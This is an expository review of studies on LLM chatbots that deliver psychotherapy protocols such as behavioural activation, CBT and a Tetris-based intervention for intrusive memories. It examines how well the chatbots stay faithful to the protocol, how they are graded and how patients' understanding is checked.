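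The program moves through four phases mainly by counting turns, up to a limit of 18. It cannot leave the second phase until the evaluating call has found a core belief, but it can move on without meeting any of the other four milestones. A user who rejected every alternative view of the breakup could therefore still reach the closing phase on schedule. The code ensures that the model gets each phase's instructions in the right order, but not that the user does the work of each phase.

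### A reasoning layer around the model

The company Limbic adds what it calls a clinical reasoning layer to general-purpose models. In principle, such a layer can track the stage of a session and check a draft reply before the patient sees it, which would catch a premature goodbye. Limbic's summary of Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, describes the layer's effects more than how it works. The layer does little during open conversation and most during structured sessions. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports that Limbic's app combines language models with specialized machine-learning algorithms, and that its guided sessions help users explore a problem and then suggest an exercise.

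Rollwage and colleagues tested the layer on GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, and it raised clinicians' ratings of all four. This suggests that the improvement comes from the layer rather than from any one model, though Limbic was testing its own system. The layer is described only in general terms, so other developers can't tell which part produces the improvement. It might help by enforcing the order of a session, by choosing better techniques or just by giving the model more time to reason, and each of these would matter differently for fidelity.

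### Program code that holds the protocol

Devilee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Personalization and Protocol Fidelity*, argue that a prompt influences a model but cannot bind it. They would keep the protocol in separate software and leave the model only the wording. The software controls four things:

- **Role:** what kind of system this is, and when it must stop altogether.
- **Phase:** what the model may do in the current phase.
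- **State:** what the patient has completed, and when the session may move on.
- **Log:** a record of every decision and transition.

The paper's example is Competitive Memory Training, a seven-phase form of CBT for people with low self-esteem. In the first phase, patients put their negative beliefs about themselves into words, and the model may reflect and summarize but not challenge or reframe. In the fifth phase, the model may bring up situations that make the patient insecure, but only if the patient has met the criteria, and stop rules apply if distress escalates. This is a position paper, so it has no test results for the design.

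Such a system, if built for behavioural activation, would handle the tired swimmer's message differently. The software's record shows that she is in the planning phase and has chosen an activity but no time. A checking step processes her message, fills in Saturday at ten and records that she wants to stop. Planning is now complete, so the program looks up which phases may follow. The list includes problem solving but not closing, so the program instructs the model to acknowledge that she is tired and ask one question about what might get in the way. The model writes the reply, and the program logs the change of phase.

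The software also needs a rule for when she insists on stopping. A sensible rule would let her go and record that the discussion of obstacles was skipped, so that the next session could begin with it. With the single prompt, a researcher would have to read the transcript to find out that the step was missing.

Code can reliably enforce only what it can count or look up, such as the order of phases or the number of messages. Another language model usually judges whether an answer meets a criterion. If she had answered the question about obstacles with "nothing really", a lenient checker would have marked the step as complete. The rules for each phase also reach the model as text, so it can fail to follow them, as it can with a system prompt, unless a further check screens its reply before she sees it.

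*Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot with both kinds of control. It delivers the Self-Attachment Technique, a self-administered treatment based on attachment theory, through a program with 12 states. The code requires at least two messages from the user about their feelings before the session can move on. GPT-4o then classes the user's mood as positive or negative, and if it is classed as positive, the program skips the exploration of what happened. A user who says she is fine out of politeness could therefore miss that part even though the program followed its rules.

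### What enforcement costs

In *Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents* (2024), Wasenmüller, Hilbert and Benzmüller measured the conflict between following a script and following the patient's lead. They wrote a CBT script with eight sections and rules for moving between them, then tested two versions of a chatbot that used it. In one version, a single model did everything. In the other, one model judged whether a section was complete, another chose the next section, and a third talked to the patient. All the models were GPT-4o mini, and each version held 50 conversations with simulated patients.

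| | One model | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Next section was one the script allowed | 86.8% | 94.2% |
| First reply in a new section fitted the conversation | 96.9% | 87.6% |
| Average time per turn | 2.8 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

The three models followed the script more often, but their transitions were less smooth. The chatbot sometimes asked patients how they were doing after they had already told it, because a new section included that question.

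A higher score for following the script was not always better for the patient. More than 80% of the forbidden moves were jumps from choosing an exercise straight to the end of the session. In almost all of these, the simulated patient had turned down every exercise or asked to stop, and a human therapist might well have ended the session too. The script should have allowed the session to end at that point, and enforcing it more strictly would have made matters worse.

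Judging when a section is complete proved harder than choosing the next one. A GPT-4o model that checked these judgments agreed with only 45.5% of them in the single-model version and 35.7% in the other. When Wasenmüller and colleagues read the disputed cases, they found mostly small omissions, such as not asking whether the patient had more questions, and no clear failures. Either the chatbots moved on too soon or the checker was too strict, and the same uncertainty applies to any system that lets a model decide when to move to the next phase.

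A chatbot can feel natural to use even when a program enforces the steps of the treatment. Elahimanesh and colleagues compared their 12-state program with a single GPT-4o model that had the same prompts joined into one. Over eight days, 66 Farsi speakers used one of these two chatbots or a plain GPT-4o companion. Users rated the 12-state version 3.96 out of 5 for naturalness, against 3.04 for the single prompt. Its messages were also shorter, averaging 230 characters against 409, probably because the model handled only one small task at a time. But the 12-state version also had a long-term memory and chose exercises to suit the user, so its results can't be credited to the program structure alone. Users rated how the chatbots felt to use, so the survey doesn't show which one delivered more of the treatment.

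Developers may also be able to script less than they once did. In *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that used motivational interviewing and CBT to encourage physical activity. In their first study, with 43 people, models that followed experts' full dialogue scripts did better than both a rule-based chatbot and an unguided model on empathy, relevance and adherence to therapeutic principles. In a looser version, experts supplied only the topics, key questions and some optional advice, and the model picked a strategy, such as asking or reflecting, before it wrote each reply. This version needed less than 40% of the scripted content and did about as well as the fully scripted one in a ten-day study, but with only 21 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

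Devilee and colleagues accept that rigid controls can prevent a good reply and that young people may lose trust in a chatbot that is too directive. They therefore control when the phases change but don't restrict the chatbot's wording. This fits the principle of flexibility within fidelity, but it works less well where the wording is part of the technique. For instance, a program can ensure that a chatbot reaches guided discovery, but the model may then simply tell patients what to conclude.

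### Whether newer models hold instructions better

Most of this machinery would be unnecessary if models followed long instructions perfectly. Tests published in 2026 had mixed results, and none used a treatment manual. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) found that recent models followed their instructions about 91% of the time at turn 3 and 90% at turn 12, with no steady decline in between. DeepSeek-v4-Flash stayed at the maximum score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had dropped 10 points by the end. The models broke rules about exact form more often than rules about meaning, which is a slight reason for caution with prompts like Kuhlmeier's, where ending a session depends on the model printing the right marker.

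Twelve turns is short for therapy; Herbener and colleagues' sessions averaged 49 messages, roughly 25 from each side. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 50-turn conversations, using rules about style and format. With one rule to follow, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% when the models had three rules from the start, and by 63% when they received the rules one after another. Gemini did best, but its accuracy with three rules ended below 60%.

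Larger models also make mistakes when they have many commitments to keep. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested this with interactive stories. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, completed 20 turns without a conflict in only 42% of runs, though this is a strict measure because a single conflict ends the run. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) directly compares GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which belongs to the generation of models behind most therapy chatbots, but it measures the quality of medical answers rather than how well models follow instructions. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions and GPT-4o scored 58.2. On follow-up questions, they scored 59.0 and 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank by about half.

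One likely cause is that the model's own replies accumulate after the original instruction. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model told to begin every reply with the letter r. It complied at first, but had stopped by the fourth turn and was still failing at the tenth. A version that kept the instruction separate from the conversation also failed at the fourth turn but was complying again at the tenth. Asking a chatbot to list the treatment's phases does not test whether it will follow them, since *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) treats reciting a rule and obeying it as separate abilities.

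Training can help. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a way to adjust how strongly a model follows an instruction, found that training on longer conversations reduced the fading. Huang and colleagues trained a model directly for CBT fidelity. Before training, it told a patient who had snapped at someone that the frustration made sense. After training, it suggested slowing down and asked what had happened when a project went off track. They count this reply as checking what the patient wants from the session, which is generous because the chatbot chose the focus itself.

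Developers who cannot retrain a model can still change its instructions during a conversation. In Canaverde and colleagues' tests, accuracy returned to its first-turn level whenever a new rule replaced the old one. *Overit* similarly switches to new instructions for each phase. In those tests, however, accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start of the conversation, so the instructions may need to be repeated during a long phase.

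## Grading an AI guide's instructions against a clinical rubric

Splitting a session into short conversations, each with its own prompt, gives a model less time to lose track of its instructions. *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma* (deBettencourt, Sakthivel and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI guide with this design, a chatbot that leads a person through the steps of a protocol. Two people graded every completed conversation on a rubric that researchers had developed for training human guides.

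### The imagery-competing task

The treatment was the imagery-competing task intervention (ICTI), which aims to reduce intrusive memories. These are mental images of a traumatic event that come to mind when the person does not want them, such as a nurse suddenly seeing the eyes of a patient who died. Most treatments for trauma require the patient to talk about the event at length, but ICTI does not. Kanstrup, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A guided single session intervention to reduce intrusive memories of work-related trauma*, describe three main steps:

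1. The person quickly lists their intrusive memories, using a few words for what they see in each, and chooses one.
2. They briefly bring that image to mind.
3. They play the falling-block game Tetris for 20 minutes while practising mental rotation, which means imagining how each upcoming block could turn to fit the gaps.

The theory is that recalling a memory leaves it open to change for a while. Picturing blocks as they turn uses the same limited mental capacity as picturing the scene, so the image should be weaker when the brain stores it again. Mental rotation is therefore a core component of the treatment, and someone who plays only for points may not do it. Kanstrup and colleagues also had players switch off the "ghost piece", an outline that shows where a block will land, presumably so that they had to imagine the landing themselves.

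The steps are simple, but human guides still needed training to deliver them. In the Kanstrup trial, guides took a four-session online course, practised through role-play, and received corrective feedback from a supervisor who watched them work with participants. In *Reducing intrusive memories after trauma via an imagery-competing task intervention* (Iyadurai, Highfield and colleagues, 2023), guides received feedback on videoed sessions until they met set competency criteria, then had weekly supervision.

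Guides do not have to be therapists. In the trial reported in *A digital imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories* (Beckenstrom, Bonsall and colleagues, 2026), two of the three guides were research assistants. Psychology students without specialist mental health training guided the eight women in *Reducing Intrusive Trauma Memories Using a Brief Mental Imagery Competing Task Intervention*, a case series from Iceland. Much of the skill seems to lie in explaining the task clearly and correcting misunderstandings, which a language model could plausibly do.

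### What the AI guide taught

deBettencourt and colleagues tested their guide between June and October 2024 on 100 healthy adults from the San Francisco Bay Area. Each participant sat alone in a room and watched about 11.5 minutes of distressing clips, including car accidents, war footage and surgery. Films like these give healthy people intrusive memories, so researchers can test a treatment before trying it on trauma survivors.

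After a rest, all the participants recalled the worst moments of the film. Half of them, chosen at random, then spent 15 minutes playing a falling-block game using mental rotation, while the other half listened to a podcast about classical piano. Everyone logged their intrusive memories for a week, and the game group reported fewer.

The guide ran on GPT-4 with a custom prompt and no extra training. It explained each task in short segments, asked participants to restate them and answered questions. There were five conversations:

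1. **Watching the film:** become immersed in the scenes and imagine them happening to yourself or someone you care about.
2. **Playing the game:** use the controls, practise mental rotation and don't try to maximize the score.
3. **Recognizing intrusive memories:** they are visual images from the film that come to mind unintentionally.
4. **Understanding the log:** why the study needs an accurate record.
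5. **Filling in the log:** how to enter each memory on a phone or computer.

Only the second conversation taught the treatment technique, and the podcast group skipped it because their task needed only a line of written text. The first conversation prepared people for a film that no patient would have to watch, and the other three covered recording symptoms, which human guides also teach. About 440 conversations were complete enough to grade, and at most 50 of them, or about one in nine, concerned the game.

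The AI guide taught the protocol but did not deliver all of it. The team kept the AI out of the memory reminder because participants might disclose sensitive information at that point. Fixed on-screen text asked participants to picture the scenes that stood out and describe each in five to seven words.

The reminder may well be the hardest step for a guide. A trauma survivor might start telling the whole story or become upset, and the guide has to keep the recall brief without seeming cold. The grades provide no evidence of how a chatbot would handle this. Human guides also watch whether a person is engaged in the task, which the AI guide could not do. The team recorded pupil size as a sign of mental effort but analysed it only after the sessions.

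### The seven levels of the rubric

The rubric gives each conversation a single score for the quality of the instruction:

| Score | Level | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absence | The guide gives no explanation, or one that nobody could follow |
| 1 | Major problems | The guide leaves out key elements |
| 2 | Novice | The explanation lacks detail or clarity and is hard to understand |
| 3 | Advanced beginner | The guide is too strict or too permissive, or otherwise gets in the way of understanding |
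| 4 | Competent | There are minor problems, such as being slightly strict or slightly permissive |
| 5 | Proficient | The explanation is accurate, with minimal issues |
| 6 | Excellence | The explanation is accurate and efficient even when the participant has difficulties |

"Strict" and "permissive" describe how readily the guide accepts a participant's restatement of the instructions.

The rubric derives from the CTS-R, the Newcastle revision of the cognitive therapy scale. Kanstrup and colleagues adapted the structure of the CTS-R to assess human guides, and deBettencourt and colleagues closely followed their rubric. The labels from "novice" to "proficient" come from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's earlier account of the stages by which a learner advances from novice to expert.

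These labels changed meaning between the CTS-R and the instruction rubric. On the CTS-R, a competent therapist sees how the tasks of therapy fit together and plans accordingly. The instruction rubric mostly measures clarity and strictness, so "competent" there means competent at giving instructions, a much narrower skill than therapy.

The same score also means different things on the two scales. According to *The Revised Cognitive Therapy Scale* (2001), therapists' scores should cluster around the midpoint of 3, with few at the extremes. On the instruction rubric, a 3 means that the guide's faults interfere with understanding, so an average of 3 would be a poor result.

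If the guide leaves out a key element, the conversation can score no higher than 1, however well the guide explains everything else. This is a strength of the rubric, because averaging separate items, as the Q-BAS does, can hide an omission. But the team then averaged each participant's scores across conversations, which can also hide an omission. A participant whose game conversation scored 1 and whose other four scored 5 would average 4.2, above "competent", without having learned the treatment.

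The single score also combines the explanation with the check on understanding, so a developer who sees a 4 cannot tell which of the two to improve. It does little to prevent the halo effect that Young and Beck warned about, because graders who like a guide's manner have no separate items that might make them notice a specific weakness.

### Two invented conversations, graded 3 and 5

In both examples, the guide explains that the arrow keys move and turn the blocks, that the player should picture how a block could turn before pressing anything, and that the score doesn't matter. It then asks the volunteer to put this in her own words.

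In the first conversation, she writes, "I use the arrows and try to clear as many lines as I can." The guide replies, "Perfect, you've got it! You're ready to play."

This conversation earns a 3. The explanation covered every key element, so a 1 would be too harsh, but the guide was far too permissive. Her answer replaced mental rotation with the goal of scoring points, so she will probably play an ordinary game of Tetris.

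In the second conversation, she gives the same answer, but the guide replies, "You've got the controls. Clearing lines isn't the aim, though. What should you be doing in your mind while a block falls?" She writes, "Oh, imagining it turned different ways until I see where it fits?" The guide says this is exactly right and tells her to keep doing it even if it slows her down.

This conversation earns a 5 because the guide asked about what was missing and accepted her wording. It falls short of a 6 because the guide did not remind her to look ahead to the upcoming blocks, and because one easily corrected slip is hardly the kind of difficulty the top level is meant for. If the guide had made her try again until she used the words "mental rotation", it would have been slightly strict, and a 4 would be fairer.

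Another grader could reasonably give the first conversation a 2, because the volunteer left with the wrong idea. The line between "too permissive" and "slightly permissive" is also a matter of judgment.

### What the graders found

The two graders reviewed each completed conversation and agreed on a whole-number score. They graded all conversations of the same type together. The average score across participants was 4.01 (95% confidence interval 3.92 to 4.10), which corresponds to "competent".

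| Conversation | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the film | 4.01 | 3.88 to 4.14 |
| Playing the game | 4.00 | 3.80 to 4.20 |
| Recognizing intrusive memories | 4.07 | 3.91 to 4.23 |
| Understanding the log | 3.72 | 3.59 to 3.87 |
| Filling in the log | 4.27 | 4.08 to 4.44 |

deBettencourt and colleagues describe these scores as consistent and do not explain why the fourth conversation did worst. The fifth may have done best because the guide had help: participants also watched video tutorials and filled in an example entry.

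The averages do not show how much individual conversations varied. For the game, the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.72 points. If the graders gave only 3s, 4s and 5s, about a quarter of the game conversations must have scored 3, the level at which the guide's faults interfere with understanding. The real share could be different, since a few 2s and 6s would produce the same spread. The paper does not report how many conversations received each score, which would be more useful than the mean to anyone deciding whether to rely on the guide.

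Scores were almost the same in the two arms of the trial, at 4.02 for the game group and 4.00 for the podcast group. A difference was unlikely, because both groups had the same prompts in the four conversations they shared, and the model had no information about the groups and no memory of earlier conversations. deBettencourt and colleagues interpret the similar scores as evidence that the guide was competent and impartial. The similarity is reassuring for the trial, because neither group got better instructions about the log, but it is weak evidence of the guide's skill.

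Other checks were favourable. The 72 participants who had time for a survey gave the guide an average of 4.41 out of 5 on questions such as whether its instructions were easy to understand. The team read all the conversations and found no harmful or offensive content. GPT-4o, given the same rubric, produced a similar average score.

### Was the guide competent?

The grading was exploratory. Before the trial, the team had registered only one hypothesis, about the number of intrusive memories, and had not set a score that the guide needed to reach, so they could have called an average of 3.6 or 4.4 a success just as easily. However, they did not use the rubric when they wrote the prompts, so they had not tuned the guide to score well on it.

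More seriously, nobody graded a human guide alongside the AI. In a preprint from June 2025, deBettencourt and colleagues wrote that the AI had not yet reached the standard of human guides. In the published version, they wrote that it fell short of the top score, which trained human guides should ideally reach. Neither version includes a score for any human guide, so readers can't tell whether people would average 4.2 or 5.8 on the same task. In a fair comparison, trained guides would give the same instructions by text chat, and graders would not know which transcripts came from a person.

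Without that comparison, the scores are reasonable evidence that GPT-4 could usually explain simple tasks to cooperative adults, but not that it could replace a trained guide. The participants were also easier to teach than many patients would be. All were fluent in English, about 60% had at least a bachelor's degree, and none reported a recent traumatic experience. Intrusive memories can disrupt concentration, so trauma survivors may need more patience and repetition than the guide had to provide to these healthy volunteers.

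Readers also can't tell how closely the two graders agreed, because neither version of the paper reports separate ratings or a measure of agreement. A caption in the preprint describes their scoring as independent, but the methods in both versions describe a consensus score. The narrow confidence interval around 4.01 reflects differences between participants, not between graders. Another pair might have consistently scored higher or lower. A shift of 0.7 points, the gap between licensed psychotherapists and trainees in Kuhlmeier's study, would move this guide's average to about 3.3 or 4.7.

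The graders did not know which group a participant was in, except in the game conversations, where the content revealed it. This partial blinding helps reduce bias in the comparison between the two groups, but not in the overall score, because the study had no human guides and the graders always knew they were scoring the AI.

The team excluded unfinished conversations from the grading. Five participants did not complete the fifth conversation, mostly for lack of time, and two of them had not completed the fourth either. Even if all seven missing conversations had scored 1, the overall average would have dropped by only about 0.05 points. But the preprint also reports that an experimenter had to instruct six participants in person, two of them because they had not understood. The average does not reflect this help, which a patient using the guide at home would not have.

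All four authors have a financial interest in the work. Three hold equity in Ruby Neurotech, where they work, and the fourth, Emily Holmes, developed ICTI and holds a trademark for it through another company. They disclose these interests, which do not show that the scores are too high. But the paper does not identify the graders, and its list of shared data includes memory counts, gameplay and pupil size but not the conversations with the guide. If the team released those transcripts with personal details removed, outside raters could score them.

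## Checking that the patient has understood

A grade for instructions measures what the guide wrote, but a patient can read an accurate explanation and still misunderstand it. If that patient then plays Tetris just to score points, a rater would still find every required component in the transcript, even though the patient has not carried out the treatment as intended.

Patients can easily misunderstand an instruction. Singh, Kanstrup and colleagues (2022), in *A first remotely-delivered guided brief intervention to reduce intrusive memories*, describe mental rotation as one of the harder instructions to grasp. Their plan for a trial with human guides included a video about it before the game and a reminder afterwards, because players may just watch the block entering the game and swipe as usual. A misunderstanding can also persist after the session. When Kanstrup and colleagues ran the trial,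 participants could repeat the task on their own but could no longer watch the videos, so they had to rely on memory.

Some evidence suggests that the game alone is not enough. In an earlier experiment, which Beckenstrom and colleagues used to plan their own trial, the full procedure worked better than Tetris without the memory reminder by 0.71 standard deviations. That result concerns the reminder rather than mental rotation, but it suggests that a patient who misses a component loses some of the benefit.

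The simplest check is to ask patients whether they understood. Coleman (2026) warns in *Does that make sense?* that relying on their answers undermines the quality and safety of care. Patients may say yes out of politeness, and those who have misunderstood often don't know it. The favourable survey in the AI guide study has the same problem, since one item asked participants whether the chatbot had done a good job of ensuring they understood.

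### Teach-back in ordinary health care

Teach-back is a comprehension check in which patients restate instructions in their own words. *Using the teach-back method to improve postpartum maternal-infant health* describes it as a cycle in which the nurse or doctor explains something simply, asks the patient to restate it, corrects any mistakes and asks again until the patient gets it right. The paper cites studies in which patients accurately recalled less than half of what professionals told them.

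Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, stress that teach-back tests how clearly the professional explained, not the patient's memory. In show-back, a variant for practical skills, a parent might measure out a dose of medicine while the nurse watches.

Reviews disagree about how much teach-back achieves. *Teach-back*, a systematic review covering many kinds of patients, found that 95% of studies reported benefits, but most of them measured learning immediately after the teaching. Şenol and colleagues, who are more cautious, reviewed nine randomized trials with 1,299 participants and found that the clearest benefit was that caregivers gave children safer and more accurate doses. Several of these trials combined teach-back with pictures, dosing tools or demonstrations, any of which could have produced the improvement.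 One trial isolated teach-back by adding it to counselling with visual aids for about half of 85 caregivers, and it made no significant difference to how accurately they measured out a child's toothpaste.

The findings on knowledge are mixed too. Şenol and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis in adults that found no consistent effect on knowledge, although patients became more confident and followed health advice better. In heart disease, *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* lists knowledge and self-care among the most consistent improvements.

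Teach-back therefore seems best suited to a concrete task that the patient is about to do. The Tetris-like game fits because participants play it minutes after the explanation. The diary of intrusive memories fits less well because participants have to remember for a week what counts as an intrusive memory.

Software may have an advantage here, because clinicians use teach-back less than they think. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a study in which medical residents believed they used it 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. Training raised actual use to 53%. Developers can instruct a chatbot to ask a teach-back question for every segment.

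### The AI guide's loop

deBettencourt and colleagues built a form of teach-back into each of their guide's conversations:

1. Explain a short segment of the instructions.
2. Ask the participant to summarize it in their own words.
3. Compare the summary with the original instructions.
4. If key points are missing, point them out, ask for a revised summary and return to step 3.
5. If the summary is complete, move on to the next segment.

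GPT-4 made the comparison in step 3 itself, so the whole check depended on the model's judgment of what counted as complete.

Step 4 differs slightly from ordinary teach-back. A clinician who hears a poor summary should explain again, preferably in different words, because the first explanation may have been unclear. The AI guide gave feedback and then asked participants to revise their summary. This turns the summary into a task with a correct answer, and in a text chat participants can usually still see the model answer on the screen.

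### When the guide is too strict or too lenient

Suppose the guide explains that an intrusive memory is a visual image from the film that comes to mind unintentionally. A volunteer writes, "It's when a scene from one of the videos flashes up in my head and I wasn't trying to think about it." This is an excellent summary, since it covers the image, the film and the lack of intention. But the guide replies that he hasn't mentioned that intrusive memories are visual, and asks him to revise his answer. He scrolls up, copies the guide's sentence and sends it back, and the guide congratulates him and moves on.

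The guide accepted his second answer, which anyone could have copied, even though his first was better evidence that he could express the idea himself. Another volunteer might believe that any thought about the film counts, including "I should wear my seatbelt more often." If she pasted in his second answer, she would pass too, and then fill her diary with thoughts that don't belong there.

A guide that is too lenient makes the opposite mistake and approves a summary that lacks a key point, which may make the patient more confident in the wrong idea. Strictness teaches people to repeat the guide's wording, and once they learn this, the check no longer measures understanding. This harm is easy to miss because strictness seems to require only more time and patience.

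For example, if 80 of 100 participants understand the instructions and 20 do not, the guide might accept 72 of the 80 and 4 of the 20 on the first attempt. It would reject the other 24, who would then copy the text and pass.

| | Passed and understood | Passed but misunderstood | Share of passes that reflect understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 72 | 4 | 95% |
| After copying | 80 | 20 | 80% |

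A pass after copying provides no information about understanding, because 80% of participants understood before the guide checked anyone, and a guide that accepted every first answer would end up with the same 80%. The feedback may have helped some of the other 20%, but we can't tell which ones from a copied sentence. Researchers who want to measure understanding should therefore score the first summary, before the guide's feedback reveals the expected answer.

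deBettencourt and colleagues suggest that future versions should be less pedantic, tolerate paraphrases and discourage participants from parroting the instructions. They do not report how often either error occurred. The grades cannot settle this, because their rubric gives the same score to a guide that is slightly strict and one that is slightly permissive.

They also suggest encouraging "higher-level responses", which could mean asking participants to apply the instructions. For example, the guide might ask whether to record a sudden worry about road safety that comes with no picture. The answer is no, but the explanation doesn't include this example, so the participant has to work it out. The guide could still misjudge the reply, though a yes-or-no answer with a reason leaves less room for argument about wording.

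### Multiple-choice questions

The earlier trials with human guides used fixed questions. Kanstrup and colleagues gave the treatment group a short quiz after the introduction, another after the description of mental rotation and a third after the instructions for the game. A researcher stayed on the call throughout and could clear up any confusion.

Singh and colleagues also planned three multiple-choice items for after the task, covering the most important thing participants had done beforehand, what they had mainly focused on during the task and roughly how long they had spent on it. Because these items concern what the patient did, they are closer to measuring enactment than the quizzes before the game, which test receipt.

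Multiple-choice items avoid the problem of wording because everyone gets the same options and no model has to interpret the answers. They would also allow a fair comparison between people taught by a chatbot and people taught by a human. But recognizing a correct answer is easier than producing one. Someone who has just watched a video on mental rotation can probably pick "imagining how the blocks could turn" from a list without knowing how to do it. After the game, the same person may pick it because it is obviously the answer the researchers want.

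Self-ratings are weaker still. Singh and colleagues asked participants to rate the statement "During the past 20 min, I followed the instructions" from 0 to 10, but someone who had misunderstood the instructions could honestly give a 10. *Using a Novel Gameplay Intervention to Target Intrusive Memories After Work-Related Trauma* describes a more specific rating, in which intensive care staff reported how well they had managed to follow the instructions for mental rotation. This could at least identify people who knew they were struggling.

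Adherence in these trials was high, but it may be a poor measure of how well patients understood. Beckenstrom and colleagues report 97% adherence in the guided session, or 33 of 34 people in the treatment group. Kanstrup and colleagues count six of 144 participants as not adhering, the same number who did not complete every component of the session, so their figure may reflect completion rather than understanding.

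### The audit of the diaries

deBettencourt and colleagues also looked at what participants did with the instructions after they went home. Over the following week, the 100 participants made 1,631 diary entries, each with a short description. The team checked every entry against the definition of an intrusive memory and excluded 8.03%, or about 131, because the description was blank or did not fit.

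The researchers conclude that the AI guide successfully conveyed the key instructions. The audit is a better test than a summary in the chat because participants had to apply the definition to their own experience, days later and without the guide. It also supports the trial's main result, since the game group still averaged fewer intrusive memories than the podcast group after the corrections (10.70 versus 19.62).

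But the audit had no comparison with human instruction, so nobody knows whether people taught by a trained guide would have had 2% of their entries excluded or 15%. The earlier trials can't provide that figure because their diaries mainly recorded how many intrusive memories people had, without a description of each one. Kanstrup and colleagues found that diary counts correlated with participants' later estimates of how often the memories had occurred (0.65 to 0.79). This shows that the two measures were consistent, but someone who wrongly counted ordinary thoughts as intrusive memories would probably do so both times.

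It is also unclear how much the chatbot contributed. The first page of the diary repeated excerpts from the guide's instructions, including a description of intrusive memories, and participants received a daily email reminder. The memory reminder used only fixed on-screen text, and all 591 entries that participants made there related to the film. That task was easier, but it shows that people can follow simple written instructions without a chatbot. A version of the study with written instructions alone would show what the conversation added.

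The audit would also miss several kinds of misunderstanding. An entry such as "crushed leg" shows that the participant had a scene from the film in mind, but not whether it came back unintentionally. If someone believed that only very upsetting images counted, they would not record the others, and the audit would not detect the missing entries. The 8.03% is a share of entries rather than of people, so it could come from a few participants who misunderstood completely or from many who each made one mistake. Some participants may also have left descriptions blank out of carelessness rather than misunderstanding.

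The diary tests only whether participants could recognize and record intrusive memories, not whether the game group understood mental rotation, which matters most for the treatment.

### Pupil size during the game

Mental rotation can't be seen directly, so deBettencourt and colleagues used an eye tracker to measure people's pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort. In the game group, pupils were clearly wider during the game than during an earlier rest period, while in the podcast group they barely changed. The game group's pupils also widened as the game got harder, across nearly 8,000 falling blocks.

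Participants with wider pupils during their task had fewer intrusive memories in the following week, with a correlation of −0.31 across the two groups. But the game group had both wider pupils and fewer intrusive memories, which could produce the correlation even if the two were unrelated within each group. The link was not reliable in either group alone. It appeared in the game group only when the analysis also accounted for pupil size during the memory reminder, and that exploratory result comes from 45 people.

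Pupils also respond to light and to emotion. The team kept the room lighting constant but did not match screen brightness between the two tasks. They argue that any difference would probably have weakened their results rather than created them. This is plausible for random flicker during the game, but if the game screen was darker than the podcast screen, that alone could have widened the players' pupils.

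Even a perfect measure of effort would not show whether players had understood the instructions, because someone chasing points as the blocks speed up is also working hard. Beckenstrom and colleagues found that a targeted memory was more likely to be absent the next day if the player had scored higher and had recalled the memory less vividly beforehand. But a high score may reflect mental rotation, years of playing Tetris, or both. To find out whether effort or score can detect mental rotation, researchers would need to compare players given these instructions with a group told to play the same game for points.

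## Clinicians' ratings of a chatbot delivering behavioural activation

Kuhlmeier's chatbot has to deliver a complete session of behavioural activation, whereas the AI guide for intrusive memories taught short tasks. Clinicians scored the chatbot on the Q-BAS, a scale for rating therapists who deliver the same treatment. Few studies have tested so directly whether a chatbot can follow a treatment manual. The results appeared in September 2026, but the chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

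### The sessions and the raters

The team began with four case vignettes, short descriptions of depressed young people that a clinic in Greifswald, Germany, uses to train therapists. To get a wider range of patients, they varied seven traits: severity of depression, age, gender, willingness to share personal information, openness to suggestions, dominance in conversation and attitude towards chatbots. One of the resulting patients, Kira, is 29 and has lost her job as a paralegal. She lies awake until dawn and sometimes thinks about ending her life. She answers questions in detail and is willing to try new things, but would rather see a human therapist.

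Each simulated patient first filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and the team replaced any whose score did not match the intended severity. GPT-4o then played both the patient and the chatbot in 48 sessions, all in German.

Ten clinicians each read three to six transcripts. All had used behavioural activation with young people, but eight were still in training, and their average clinical experience was under four years. No human therapist delivered the same session, so the study could not test whether a person would have done better.

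### The scores

| Rated from 0 to 6 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 14 Q-BAS components | 4.03 | 1.18 |
| Overall quality of the session (a separate item) | 3.94 | 1.23 |
| Assessing mood | 5.42 | 1.09 |
| Planning activities | 4.98 | 1.41 |
| Encouraging the patient to track activities and mood | 3.02 | 2.04 |
| Explaining positive reinforcement | 2.92 | 2.30 |

Thirteen of the 14 components had average ratings above 3, the scale's threshold for satisfactory delivery. The exception was explaining positive reinforcement, the principle that people tend to repeat an activity that rewards them. Its ratings varied very widely for this scale (standard deviation 2.30), so the chatbot must have explained the principle well in some sessions and hardly at all in others. The explanation was rated satisfactory in 27 of the 48 sessions, compared with 47 for assessing mood.

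The chatbot also completed all seven phases in every session, judging by the labels that the model prints. That count includes two sessions in which the clinicians gave low scores on nearly every component and Kuhlmeier reports that the chatbot struggled to complete the treatment.

### What the raters' disagreement does to the average

The ICC for the session averages was 0.55 (interval 0.15 to 0.80). Taken at face value, this means a little over half of the variation in scores comes from real differences between sessions and the rest comes from the raters, so a single session's score is a rough measure of its quality.

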